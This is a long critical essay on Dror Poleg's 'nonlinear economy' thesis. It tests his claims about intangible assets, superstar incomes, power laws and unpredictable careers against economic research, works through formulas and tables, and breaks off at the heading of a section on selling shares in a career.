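# Dror Poleg on the nonlinear economy: why work, careers and investments bring more extreme and less predictable results

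## Poleg's thesis and its starting point, the shift to intangible assets

Dror Poleg is an economic historian, author and speaker who writes about how technology changes work, cities and markets. He uses the term "the nonlinear economy" for an economy in which the same effort can produce very different results. In such an economy, a few attempts bring very large wins, many fail, and nobody can reliably predict which will succeed. He argues that digital technology has already created this economy and that artificial intelligence strengthens it.

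*About Dror Poleg* lists his master's degree in economic history from the London School of Economics, his career as a technology and private-equity executive, and a newsletter with more than 30,000 readers. Poleg also gives talks and briefings to companies, and most of his essays are short and written for a similar audience. Some of the essays give striking figures without a source, including the figure his argument starts from.

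Poleg's most compact statement of the thesis, *The Nonlinear Economy* (March 2025), begins with what companies own. Fifty years ago, most businesses dealt in physical things. Today, he writes, most of the value lies in intangible assets such as software, brands, content and know-how. Even a Tesla car or a Marriott hotel gets much of its value from the software and stories around it.

Poleg holds that making software, content and ideas resembles making a song more than making soap, so results become "unpredictable, disproportionate, and volatile". A soap factory combines known quantities in a repeatable process and gets roughly the soap it expected, while a record label can spend the same money on two songs and get one hit and one flop. Cities, companies and management methods developed around steady production, and he concludes that they no longer fit.

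The argument is weakest in moving from its first step to its second. Poleg grants that soap and cars still come from repeatable processes, but says extreme uncertainty governs all business because even soap depends on its brand. Yet a product's value can be partly intangible without its sales being erratic. A soap brand can be decades old and sell much the same amount every year.

### From star earners to a nonlinear economy

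Poleg wrote about pay before he turned to intangible assets. In *Rise of the 10X Class* (2020), he asked why the best software engineers did not earn like film stars, although one great engineer could outproduce many average ones. His answer was that software could reach the whole world, but engineers could work only for employers near home. He expected remote work to remove that limit and create a layer of professionals earning about ten times what such people had earned before. He was extending the superstar effect, which the economist Sherwin Rosen used to explain how small differences in talent become large differences in income when one seller can serve a whole market. In this version of Poleg's thesis, people succeed because they have a specific skill that somebody badly wants, and luck plays little part.

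Poleg soon gave luck a role in his argument. In *Winner Takes Most* (2021), he expected perhaps 10 to 15% of people to break away from the salaried creative class, but added that membership of the top group would "change constantly". An undated essay, *The Middle Class Is Dead. Long Live the Long Tail Class*, goes further and calls the economy a lottery in the making, in which most people will earn much less than the average. In *Productivity and Inequality*, Poleg ties the change to scalable work, whose results can reach many more customers at little extra cost. By April 2023, he was writing about "non-linear dynamics" in business generally, in an essay he also released on his podcast, *Rethinking with Dror Poleg*. In the 2025 essay, he attributed all of this to the shift to intangible assets.

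The argument has not yet come out as a book. Poleg announced one called *Winner Takes Most* in 2021, but it seems never to have appeared, since on his newsletter's front page he calls *Rethinking Real Estate* (2019) his first book and a title due in 2027 his next. In 2023 he serialised a different project, *After Office*, for paying subscribers. The book he promised in *The Nonlinear Economy* is *All Swans Are Black*, which Macmillan Business will publish on 11 March 2027. Its title plays on the "black swan", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for a rare, unforeseen event with large consequences. According to the publisher's synopsis, the book argues that such events are now the rule. For now, the thesis is available only in his essays and in interviews such as Shapiro's podcast episode *Warp Speed for Everything*, where Poleg extends the show-business comparison to industries as different from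 it as oil.

### Unequal is not the same as unpredictable

Poleg often describes the change as a shift from a "normally-distributed world" to a "power-law world". In a normal distribution, which is bell-shaped, most cases lie near the average and extreme ones are very rare. If incomes followed such a curve, with an average of $60,000 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $15,000, about 68% of people would earn between $45,000 and $75,000. Roughly one person in 32,000 would earn more than $120,000, one in 3.5 million would earn more than $135,000, and effectively no one would earn $1 million.

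In a power-law distribution most cases are small and a few very large ones make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If *m* is the lowest income, the share of people who earn more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. Doubling *x* divides the number of people above it by 2^*a*, whether *x* starts at $50,000 or $50 million. So the number of people above *x* falls slowly even at very large incomes, and it falls more slowly when the exponent *a* is smaller.

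The formula also gives the concentration of income, meaning how much of the total goes to the few at the top. The richest fraction *p* of people begins at an income of *m* × *p*^(−1/*a*). Adding up all incomes above that line and dividing by the total gives the group's share:

share of the top fraction *p* = *p*^(1 − 1/*a*)

This holds when *a* is above 1; at 1 or below, the average itself is infinite.

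| Distribution | Top 20% hold | Top 1% hold | People below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as in the example | 27% | 1.7% | 50% |
| Pareto, *a* = 3 | 34% | 5% | 70% |
| Pareto, *a* = 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 90% |

With an exponent of 3, the top fifth does only a little better than under the bell curve, so calling something a power law tells readers little unless the exponent is given. Poleg's contrast also oversimplifies the past. Pareto found this pattern among high incomes in tax records of the 1890s, long before the software industry existed, so the twentieth century did not begin with a bell curve that later gave way to a power law, though the degree of concentration at the top may have changed.

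Knowing how concentrated incomes are doesn't tell us who will be at the top. Suppose one person in a group of 100 receives half of all income each year. If it is the same person for forty years, income is extremely concentrated and perfectly predictable. If a lottery picks the person afresh each January, income is just as unequal in any given year, but nobody can foresee the winner. Lifetime incomes are also far more even. After forty years the luckiest person will typically have won two or three times and received 3 or 4% of all income, compared with half for the permanent winner. Income can also be unpredictable but hardly unequal, as it would be if a coin toss set each person's pay at $55,000 or $65,000.

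Poleg claims that the prizes are getting bigger and that the winners keep changing, and each claim needs its own evidence. The two are also in tension, because the more the winners change, the less we can tell from one year's top incomes who gets rich over a lifetime.

Economists since Frank Knight, writing in 1921, have distinguished two kinds of unpredictability: risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. Poleg's example in *The Nonlinear Economy* is roulette, where nobody can guess the next number but a sensible player can still size the bets or choose a European table over an American one. Roulette is pure risk. A European wheel has one zero and an American wheel usually two, which gives the house an edge of 2.7% and 5.3% respectively. A founder choosing between two products has no such numbers, and Poleg writes that businesses face "extreme uncertainty". It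 still makes sense for the founder to keep each bet small, but nobody can tell which product has the better odds.

### Where the 90% comes from

According to *The Nonlinear Economy*, fifty years ago 90% of the assets on the balance sheets of the S&P 500, the index of large US listed companies, were tangible, and today around 90% are intangible.

This is wrong as a statement about balance sheets. Chicago Booth's *Nvidia's Most Valuable Asset Is Not on Its Balance Sheet*, an article on research by John Kepler, Charles McClure and Christopher Stewart, explains that US accounting practice typically records buildings, machinery and raw materials on the balance sheet but leaves intangibles off. Four months after the first essay, Poleg (2025) made a version of the claim that holds up in *Are We in a Bubble?*, where he compares the book value of tangible assets, which is the value companies record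 in their accounts, with the companies' stock market value. He writes that tangible assets came to around 85% of S&P 500 valuations in 1975 and come to less than 10% now.

Poleg names no source in either essay, but the second pair of numbers closely matches estimates by Ocean Tomo, a US intellectual property firm. Ocean Tomo puts the intangible share of S&P 500 market value at 17% in 1975, 32% in 1985, 79% in 2005 and about 92% at the end of 2025. Mitchell, in *Intangible assets account for 84% of S&P 500, says researcher*, describes the intangibles Ocean Tomo counts as assets "not captured on the balance sheet", which is close to the opposite of Poleg's first wording.

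Ocean Tomo calculates a company's intangible value by subtracting its net tangible assets from its market capitalisation, the total price of its shares. It does not value patents and code individually, so the intangible share can change even when those assets do not. For example, a company with $100 million of buildings and inventory and $40 million of debt has net tangible assets of $60 million. If its shares are worth $600 million, the remainder is $540 million, or 90% of market value. If investors become pessimistic and the share price halves, the remainder falls to $240 million and the intangible share to 80%. If the company instead borrows $50 million to buy back shares at the original price, net tangible assets fall to $10 million, market value falls to $550 million, and the intangible share rises to 98%.

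So the remainder includes everything investors are paying for beyond the recorded physical assets, such as software, brands, profits expected because a company faces little competition, and hopes for growth that may not come true. It also includes any rise in the value of land that a company still records at the price it paid decades ago. Poleg partly concedes the point in *Are We in a Bubble?*, where he lists "pure hype" among the components of market value today. Hype may well help explain share prices, but nobody produces it as an asset the way a studio produces a song, and the second step of his argument is about production.

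Global figures show how much market prices can affect such estimates. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reports in *The Value of Corporate Intangible Assets Worldwide* that the total fell in 2022, then grew by 28% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, a rise of more than half in two years. The world's stock of know-how and software surely did not grow that fast, and WIPO attributes part of the growth to rising market valuations.

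Company takeovers offer a better check, because the buyer has to put a value on each asset it acquires. Kepler, McClure and Stewart find that intangibles make up a little over half of the value of acquired assets, up from about a third in the early 2000s, with customer data alone at about 23%. Acquired companies are not a representative sample of all companies, and these figures are shares of acquired assets rather than of market value. The rise still supports Poleg, but the share is well below nine tenths.

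The timing also fits Poleg's thesis poorly. In Ocean Tomo's series, the intangible share rose fastest between 1985 and 2005. In a 2015 release, Ocean Tomo put it at 84%, and its chief executive thought it might have peaked. It has stayed near 90% since 2020. If a growing intangible share makes results more extreme, much of the effect should have been visible before remote work, TikTok or ChatGPT existed. Poleg could reply that companies and careers take decades to adjust, but then the recent technologies would explain less than his essays suggest.

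### How intangible investment behaves

The economists Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake offer stronger evidence for the first claim in *Capitalism without Capital* (2017). They measure what businesses invest each year, counting software, research, design, branding, staff training and better ways of organising work as well as machines and buildings. This measure does not jump when share prices do, though it still requires someone to decide how much of an advertising budget counts as a lasting investment. It shows that intangible investment overtook physical investment in the major developed economies by about the time of the 2008 financial crisis. The shift is therefore real, but much smaller than the stock-market figure implies.

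They also explain why the shift might matter, through four properties that intangible assets tend to have:

- They scale. A company can use one piece of software in a thousand places at once, while a second factory costs about as much as the first.
- Their costs are sunk. A failed factory leaves land and machines to sell, and a failed app usually leaves nothing that anyone will buy.
- They spill over. Competitors can copy a design or an idea, so the company that paid for it may not be the one that profits.
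- They have synergies. A music player is worth far more once somebody combines it with software and licensing deals.

Scale and sunk costs together produce something close to the pattern Poleg describes, since scale raises the best possible result and sunk costs lower the worst. Spillovers and synergies make the result harder to forecast because it depends on what other companies do. This supports his second step better than the comparison with hit songs does, and it doesn't rely on the 90% figure.

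It does not fully support his claim about "all business", though. People made enormous fortunes from physical assets in railways and steel, as Poleg notes in *Rise of the 10X Class*, where he quotes the economist Alfred Marshall on the businessmen of 1890. Much intangible spending also has fairly predictable results. A supermarket chain that trains its cashiers is making an intangible investment, and it can probably forecast the result about as well as a soap factory can.

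## Why a few people earn most of the income

A company can sell one piece of software a million times, but the programmer who wrote it usually earns one salary. In *Rise of the 10X Class*, which he later retitled *Rise of the Scalable Class*, Poleg tries to explain this gap, starting with singers, and predicts that it will close for a large group of professionals.

### From the opera house to the software team

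In 1801 the soprano Elizabeth Billington earned about £10,000, which Poleg puts at £750,000 in 2020 money. Nearly a century later, Alfred Marshall noticed that the best barristers, doctors, singers and jockeys were earning more than ever, while people of moderate ability in the same occupations were falling behind. He attributed almost all of this to the general growth of wealth, which let more clients pay a premium for the best. But singers could only perform in person, and Marshall doubted that any would earn much more than Billington while a voice could reach so few people.

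The phonograph soon removed that limit, and radio, film and television followed. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen named two conditions that together produce enormous incomes. One is imperfect substitution, meaning that several mediocre performances do not make up for a single excellent one. The other is a joint consumption technology, such as a record or a broadcast, that lets one performer serve any number of people at little extra cost.

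Suppose 100,000 people want to hear a singer, and all of them slightly prefer Anna to Beth. If Anna can sing 100 nights a year in a hall with 500 seats, she reaches 50,000 people and Beth gets the rest. Once both can sell recordings, Anna can supply all 100,000, and Beth sells nothing unless she cuts her price, even though neither's singing has changed. This result depends on both Anna's ability to supply everyone and the audience's preference for her. An excellent plumber still has to visit each house, and a weather forecaster can reach millions but can't charge much if ten others are just as accurate.

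Poleg's examples show how far the limit has moved. Frank Sinatra earned nearly $4 million in 1958, when the chief executive of U.S. Steel earned $300,000. In 2020 Charli D'Amelio, a 16-year-old TikTok star, made $48,000 per post, and Poleg calculates that with one video a day she could earn 20 times as much as Billington. (That assumes every video brings in the full fee.)

Poleg then asks why programmers' pay had not become as unequal. Top programmers seem hard to replace with average ones. Studies going back to 1968 reported that some programmers were about ten times as productive as others, and a Google vice-president said a top engineer was worth 300 times as much as an average one. By that estimate, if the average engineer earned $100,000, the top one should have earned $30 million, but Google paid far less. Poleg blames geography, since few companies could compete to hire engineers who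 had to work near home.

Poleg expects remote work to create a layer of "micro-stars", professionals who earn less than the biggest names in their field and need not be the best at anything. D'Amelio is not the world's best dancer, but she has a combination of traits that a particular audience wants, and Poleg expects employers to become just as choosy. He predicts that companies that keep hiring locally will lose out to competitors with better staff. "Interchangeable" employees will lose their jobs, though he thinks some will find niches of their own.

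Geography doesn't convincingly explain Google's pay. Google's engineers in Silicon Valley already lived within driving distance of Apple, Facebook and hundreds of start-ups, so if a shortage of nearby employers held pay down, it should have done so least there. Two other causes seem at least as likely, and remote work changes neither. Engineers at Google achieve so much partly because of its computers, data and users, which they can't take to another employer. Rival employers also may not know who wrote the best code.

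Rosen's theory fits people who sell copies of their work, such as an app or an online course, much better than it fits employees. A singer can sell a record to a million people at once, but an engineer with a remote job works for one employer. Having more employers to choose from should raise her pay, but those employers can also choose from many more applicants. Yet Poleg expected many members of the 10X class to remain employees.

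### The average fitness instructor

In *Productivity and Inequality*, Poleg contrasts scalable work with factory work. When factory workers could each make more goods per hour, millions of them got a raise. In scalable work, a few people can account for the whole increase in productivity. He writes that fitness instructors are on average 50 times as productive as they were 20 years ago, but that a few dozen of them are 5,000 or 50,000 times as productive and 99.9% are no more productive than before.

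He gives no source for these numbers, but they are easy to check for consistency. Take 1,000 instructors who each produce one unit, and let one of them become a star:

| The star's output | Average output | Median output | Star's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 51 | 1 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 6 | 1 | 83% |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.2% |

Poleg's average is correct only if nearly all the stars are at the 50,000 end of the range. The median, the output of the instructor in the middle, stays the same. A government that looked only at the average would conclude the profession was thriving.

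The last row uses another of Poleg's figures: instructors at Peloton, the exercise-bike company, earn 12 times as much as their offline peers. That increase is tiny beside a 50,000-fold rise in reach, so most of the value from the bigger audience must go to others, presumably the company and its customers. Reaching more people makes a large income possible, but how much the star earns also depends on who owns the platform and how easily they could replace her.

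The example also understates the harm to the other 999. It assumes their output stays the same, although the star's new customers may well include people who used to attend their classes.

### How much of the music do the hits take?

The writer Chris Anderson expected the internet to make hits less dominant. In 2004 a typical record shop stocked about 40,000 songs, while the online service Rhapsody offered about 500,000. The shop needed every title to sell well, but Rhapsody could make money from songs that sold only a few copies each. Anderson called these slow sellers the "long tail" and thought they could take a much larger share of sales.

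In *The Long Chin*, Poleg replies that the hits grew instead. He cites Will Page, a former chief economist of Spotify, who found that the 40,000 most popular albums draw 88% of streams on Spotify and Apple Music. At ten songs per album, that is 400,000 songs out of more than 70 million, or about 0.6%. Poleg understates his evidence when he describes musicians' income as skewed towards "the top 20%" and puts the tail's share at "80% or less". By Page's figure, all the songs outside the top 0.6% draw only 12% of streams. A Pareto distribution would need an exponent of about 1.03 to be that top-heavy, compared with 1.16 for an 80/20 split.

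Part of this apparent concentration comes from counting every track in the catalogue, though. Poleg reports that Spotify adds 40,000 tracks a day, most of them probably by people who had never recorded before and don't expect to earn anything. If amateurs uploaded another 70 million songs that nobody played, the hits would fall to 0.3% of the catalogue and music would look twice as concentrated, even though no musician would earn less.

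Poleg is optimistic about how many people can make a living, which is a more informative measure. He writes that the head of the distribution holds ten times as many songs as in 2004 and has room for hundreds of thousands of new superstars across many professions. But his 2004 number is the stock of one record shop and his later one is the number of songs behind 88% of streams, so the tenfold growth comes from comparing two different things. Popular musicians also release several albums, so 40,000 albums probably come from well under 40,000 acts worldwide.

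Later figures are mixed. In Every's *Power Laws Have More Power Than You Think* (2023), the media analyst Doug Shapiro looked at the roughly 1,000 songs that entered Spotify's weekly global top 200 in 2017 and again in 2022, and found listening extremely concentrated on the biggest hits in both years. But the combined share of Spotify's streams held by the three major labels and Merlin, a partnership of independent labels, fell from 87% in 2017 to 77% in 2021. The drop suggests that smaller suppliers gained ground, though it doesn't measure how much listening went to hits. US box office revenue became more concentrated between 2000 and 2022, while the top tenth of original series on Netflix fell from about 95% of demand in 2018 to about 75% in 2022.

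Shapiro concludes that the biggest hits and the tail are both growing at the expense of the middle. If so, Poleg is right about the top and Anderson was partly right about the tail, but a broad layer of micro-stars would have to earn a living in the shrinking middle.

### What television did to entertainers' pay

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the arrival of American television to test whether technology caused the gap. This is a better test than stories about Sinatra and TikTok, which can't separate the effect of technology from the many other things that changed at the same time. Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local performers, who were used to crowds of a few hundred, a much larger audience. The government decided which places got stations first based on fixed characteristics such as population, so the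 timing did not depend on how well local entertainers were doing.

Koenig used the censuses from 1940 to 1970 to compare actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers across 722 local labour markets. A television station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers who were among the top 1% of US earners, raising it by 4 percentage points from a base of about 4%. Between the 95th and 99th percentiles, the estimated increase was about half, and too imprecise to rule out no effect. The number of entertainers fell from the 25th to the 90th percentile, while the share in low-paid work grew. Total employment of entertainers dropped by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal.

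Two checks make other explanations unlikely. In 1948 regulators discovered an error in their model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Entertainers' top pay did not jump in places that narrowly missed out on a station because of the freeze. Top pay also did not jump for doctors, engineers and managers in places that did get a station.

This is strong evidence for Rosen's mechanism but weaker evidence for Poleg's prediction. The gains went to a small group at the very top and shrank quickly below it. They also went mostly to people who were already doing well. Koenig looked up 1950 television stars in the 1940 census and found that about 60% had already been in the top tenth of earners and fewer than 5% in the bottom tenth.

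Videotape may be an even closer parallel to remote work, because it made performers' location matter less, as Poleg expects remote work to do for programmers. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations no longer needed local performers, because they could show recordings made elsewhere. By 1970 entertainers in places with early stations had lost their advantage. One of them, Korla Pandit, an organist with his own show in Los Angeles, failed to become a national star and reportedly went back to teaching piano and playing at events such as mall openings.

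Poleg could answer that national television had room for only a few programmes, while the internet can serve thousands of niches. That difference is real, but it may not last. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) describes a model by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which cheaper copying first raises every performer's pay and only later lets the best crowd out the rest. In that model, a large group of well-paid small stars could exist for a while and then disappear.

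Koenig told the American Economic Association in *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023) that the effect does not arise in occupations where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one. This is probably true of a lot of office work.

### Are some workers really ten times better?

Poleg's argument about programmers depends on huge differences between individuals, and psychologists disagree about how common these are. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether a normal or a Pareto distribution better fit 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For researchers, they counted papers in the top five journals of each of 54 academic fields, and the Pareto distribution fit better in all 54. They left out supervisors' ratings, reasonably, because companies often tell managers to grade on a bell curve.

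But their sample of researchers included only people who had published at least one paper in a leading journal, so anyone who tried and failed was missing. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argue that choices like this create much of the skew. They list seven conditions for a fair measure, including that it cover the full range of performers, compare similar jobs and use a fixed period of time. When they used measures that came closer to meeting these conditions, the normal distribution fitted better.

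Opportunity also matters. Marritt writes in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think it is* that home runs in baseball are very unequally spread, partly because some players bat far more often, and that the spread narrows once analysts adjust for this. Similarly, a programmer assigned to Gmail will look far more productive than an equally good one who spends two years on a product that the company cancels.

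Aguinis later revised his conclusion. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley's *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017) compared seven kinds of distribution across 229 samples, this time including bank tellers, call-centre staff and grocery checkers. A distribution with an exponential tail fit best in 75% of the samples. Extreme cases are more common in such a distribution than under a bell curve but much rarer than under a power law. In a plain exponential distribution, the top tenth of workers produce 33% of the output and the top hundredth about 6%. In the paper's example of a power law, the top tenth produce 99.5%.

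Many jobs have stars, but in most of them the stars are probably not on the scale of pop music. This matters more for Poleg's argument than for Rosen's theory, in which small differences in talent can produce large differences in pay. Poleg's argument depends on larger differences, because an ordinary employee has no recording to sell, and her employer will pay her ten times the usual salary only if she is worth that much more than the next applicant.

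### Has the 10X class arrived?

Song, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Firming Up Inequality*, used records that match US workers to their employers and found that two-thirds of the rise in earnings inequality between 1978 and 2013 came from growing differences between firms' average pay. These differences grew because high earners increasingly worked for high-paying firms and alongside other high earners, not because firms began paying the same kind of worker more or less. Only a third of the rise happened within firms, where much of it should appear if individual stars were pulling away from their colleagues across the economy.

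Wilmers and Aeppli (2021), in *Consolidated Advantage*, similarly attribute up to two-thirds of the rise in wage inequality since 1999 to a closer link between well-paid occupations and well-paid workplaces. A software engineer, for instance, may benefit both from being in a well-paid occupation and from working at a company that pays everyone well.

These results do not rule out a superstar effect. Song and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of log earnings, which reflects the whole range of pay and barely changes when a few people become very rich. A few companies could also be hiring many of the superstars. But most of the growth in ordinary pay gaps seems to have come from changes in who works with whom, rather than from exceptional people out-earning their coworkers.

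Both studies describe the labour market before remote work became common, so they can't show whether it has created a 10X class. That part of Poleg's thesis remains unproven. If 10% of a profession came to earn ten times as much and nobody else's pay changed, average pay in the profession would rise by 90%. With 15% it would rise by 135%. Even if everyone else's pay fell by half, the average would still rise by 45% in the 10% case. Changes that large would appear in ordinary wage statistics, so the claim could be tested without a special study of stars.

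## Why results are harder to predict, and how Poleg says to respond

Poleg doubts that members of a 10X class will keep their places in it. Average pay could show whether such a class exists, but not whether the same people stay in it. In *Winner Takes Most*, Poleg told the business professor Scott Galloway that people who have a big success today have no idea what they will do tomorrow. He included himself, saying that at forty he saw himself "fighting for survival" for the rest of his career. By 2025 he was applying the idea to careers in general. In *Why Careers Are Becoming Like Showbiz*, an interview with Ollie on Work, he contrasts the old 40-year "paint by numbers" career with one of constant experiments and uncertain outcomes.

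Poleg claims that a song can fail even if an equally good one succeeds, and that a singer can fail even if her last song was a hit.

### Eight copies of the same music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close to rerunning history to see whether a hit would flop the second time. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruits from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with zero downloads and had the same songs and the same kind of audience, so only chance could make them differ.

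In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on the hits than they were among people who chose without seeing the counts. The hits also varied from world to world. The researchers compared each song's share of downloads across every pair of worlds, so a song with 8% in one world and 2% in another would have a gap of six points. On average, these gaps were bigger than the gaps between random halves of the group that chose without seeing the counts.

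In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Inequality and unpredictability both increased. Quality, measured by how popular a song was among people who chose independently, still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Rosen's theory can't explain this. If buyers know who is better, as the theory assumes, the same singer should win in every world. The experiment supports Poleg's claim that the same product can have very different results. It also suggests why results might be getting harder to predict, since apps show people what others have chosen more prominently than record shops did. But Salganik and colleagues did not measure any change over time, and pop charts and best-seller lists are much older than apps.

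The experiment also can't show whether winners repeat their success, because every band was unknown and had one song. A famous band already has fans when it releases its next song. Also, most workers don't depend on a crowd of strangers who can see a download count.

### Have ordinary careers become less stable?

If careers in general are becoming more like show business, people's earnings should swing more from year to year than they used to. Surveys long suggested that they did. Bloom, Guvenen and colleagues (2019), in *The Great Micro Moderation*, checked this against Social Security records for 1978 to 2013 and found that earnings volatility had fallen by about a third. It fell in every income group, whether measured over one year or five. The researchers suspect the surveys were misleading because so many participants dropped out. The most widely used survey began with a sample of families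 in 1968 and had lost 51% of them by 1989.

In the same records, inequality rose and earnings became more persistent. One year's pay became a better predictor of the next year's, which is nearly the opposite of how a lottery works.

Other researchers doubt that volatility fell so much. Moffitt, Bollinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling Trends in U.S. Male Earnings Volatility*, applied the same methods to six data series on working men and found little sign of a significant trend since the mid-1980s. *Interpreting Cohort Profiles of Lifecycle Earnings Volatility*, a 2024 Census Bureau working paper, finds a strong fall until the mid-1990s and relative stability for men after that. None of these studies finds a large rise since the 1980s. However, Moffitt and colleagues' main results exclude the top and bottom 1% of earners, so they would miss most superstars.

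*Changing Income Risk across the US Skill Distribution* (2025), by Braxton, Herkenhoff and colleagues, gives Poleg more support. They separate temporary changes in earnings from persistent ones. A salesman who misses one bonus has a temporary loss, while a typesetter whose trade disappears has a persistent one. They find that temporary risk has declined since the 1980s but persistent risk has risen by 12.5%. The rise is concentrated among high-skill workers and related to the adoption of new technology. In the working-paper version, they also report that risk rose more in occupations where employers advertised for more computer skills, and they find no link between the increase in risk and the decline of unions or manufacturing.

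These are the workers Poleg writes about, and this is the cause he proposes. But the change is modest, because a 12.5% rise in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, means the typical shock has grown by only about 6%.

Poleg is also right that the people at the top keep changing. Splinter and Larrimore (2026), in *Income Mobility of the Top One Percent*, used US tax returns going back to the 1970s and found that 31% of the top 1% drop out within a year and 63% are no longer there after ten years. If places were assigned at random each year, 99% would drop out. But the exit rates show no clear trend over the whole period, and the ten-year rate has declined slightly in recent decades. Some exits also have little to do with unpredictable careers. About a fifth of those who left over a decade had stopped working, and someone who sells a business may spend just one year at the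 top because the income figures include capital gains.

Annual figures do hide instability within the year. *Earnings Instability* uses payroll records to show that most US workers' pay varies substantially from month to month, especially for low-paid hourly workers, whose employers keep changing their hours. These workers face the uncertainty Poleg describes but have no chance of a huge win.

### Is it rational to overestimate unlikely events?

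Poleg gives his main advice on how to live with uncertainty in *Thinking Fast and Slopes* (2023). It starts from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, losses hurt more than equal gains please, and people give unlikely events too much weight, which helps explain why they buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Poleg's argument runs as follows:

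1. Prospect theory assumes that people know the possible consequences and that outcomes follow a normal distribution.
2. Results have become harder to predict, because more effort no longer reliably produces more output.
3. Fewer outcomes follow a normal distribution, so rare events have much larger effects.
4. People who lose everything can't play again, so they must avoid ruin. But they can't avoid gambling, because the apparently safe choice also has unknown consequences.
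5. People should therefore prepare for extreme losses and also make bold bets. Overestimating unlikely events is "not irrational — it's optimal".

The first premise is only half right. Prospect theory assumes that people know the odds, but it doesn't need a normal distribution and applies to lottery tickets too. In *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries* (2023), the podcaster Joseph Walker asked Kahneman how the theory fits with Taleb's work on black swans. Kahneman agreed with Taleb that nobody can really estimate the probabilities of extreme events, and said prospect theory does not describe how people should think in Taleb's world. Taleb welcomed this on Twitter and concluded that there is no "bias" in such circumstances.

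Taleb's point is that past records may not reveal the risk of an extreme event. Suppose a certain kind of crash has a 1% chance of happening each year. There is a 61% chance that 50 years of records will contain no such crash, and nobody could tell from those records alone whether one was possible. Physics rules out a person 500 kilometres tall, but Taleb told Walker in another interview that nothing rules out the equivalent in finance.

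It doesn't follow that people should overestimate the probability. If nobody can estimate it, nobody can tell which estimates are too high. Kahneman also said that the size of the consequences matters most. But the calculation should already include the bigger prize, so someone who also raises the probability because of it is counting the prize twice.

A more sensible version of Poleg's advice would aim for accurate estimates. If extreme events have become more common, people who rely on old records will underestimate them and should raise their estimates.

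A bet with known odds shows what overestimating can cost. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of paying back 200 times the stake and otherwise pays nothing. On average it doubles the money, but someone who stakes everything will be broke 99% of the time. The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run:

share of wealth to stake = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

Here *p* is the chance of winning and *b* is the profit on each dollar staked, which is 199. The right stake is about 0.5% of wealth. If the gamble pays only 50 times the stake, it loses half the money on average, so the right stake is zero. Someone who wrongly thinks the chance is 3% will still take it.

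The table shows what happens to people who follow the rule through 100 such gambles and win once, which is the average number of wins.

| Payout | Chance the bettor believes in | Share of wealth staked each time | Wealth after 100 gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 1% (correct) | 0.5% | up 21% |
| 200 times | 3% | 2.5% | down 52% |
| 50 times | 1% (correct) | none | unchanged |
| 50 times | 3% | 1% | down 46% |

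Overestimating the odds can turn even an excellent bet into a losing one, because the bettor stakes too much each time. But it could help people who would otherwise be too afraid of losses to ever bet.

Poleg's roulette player knows the odds, and because they are bad, the optimal stake under the Kelly rule is zero. An entrepreneur who can't estimate the probability of winning, *p*, can't use the rule to calculate an exact stake and can only keep each bet small.

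That is hard to do with a career, because nobody can put 0.5% of their working life into each of 200 professions. But 100 people who each take an independent 1% chance have a 63% chance of at least one win between them, and 500 people have a 99% chance. If they share the winnings, each has a much safer bet. The bets have to be independent, so a pool of 500 programmers gives little protection against a fall in demand for programmers.

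### Can anyone recognise a bubble?

*Are We in a Bubble?* applies the same argument to investment. Poleg answers that there is "simply no way of knowing anymore". A carmaker could discount its unsold cars or scrap them for parts, so investors had a rough idea of what they were worth. The source code of Apple's iOS might be worth $500 billion or far less, and we can learn little about its value from what it cost to write. He accepts that investors can still look at revenue and cash flows, but says the range of possible outcomes is so wide that a valuation based on these figures is little more than guesswork.

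The range can be very wide. A standard formula values a share by dividing next year's payment to shareholders by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which the payments will grow. If a share will pay $5 next year and investors require an 8% return, it is worth $100 with 3% growth, $250 with 6% and $500 with 7%.

But investors can also use the formula in reverse. If the share costs $500, the buyer is betting on 7% growth forever, which would eventually make the company bigger than the whole economy unless the economy grew just as fast. An investor doesn't need to know the right price to see that this is unlikely. The formula also works for a car factory, because a factory nobody needs is worth only its scrap value, whatever it cost to build. Physical assets didn't prevent earlier bubbles either, such as the one in British railways in the 1840s.

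Alhambra Partners quotes Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, saying as early as 2002 that it was very difficult to identify a bubble until it burst. Other investors look for signs outside the accounts. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, uses a test that doesn't require valuing source code. He told Fortune (2026) that in a bubble, executives rush to sell overpriced shares in their own companies to the public. He didn't see them doing so in early 2026 and concluded that AI shares were not in a bubble, though his test could be wrong.

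Besides sizing bets carefully, Poleg suggests reading the mood of the crowd. That may work for a skilled trader, but it can't work for everyone, because a trader who sells just before a crash needs somebody to buy.

### Selling shares in a career

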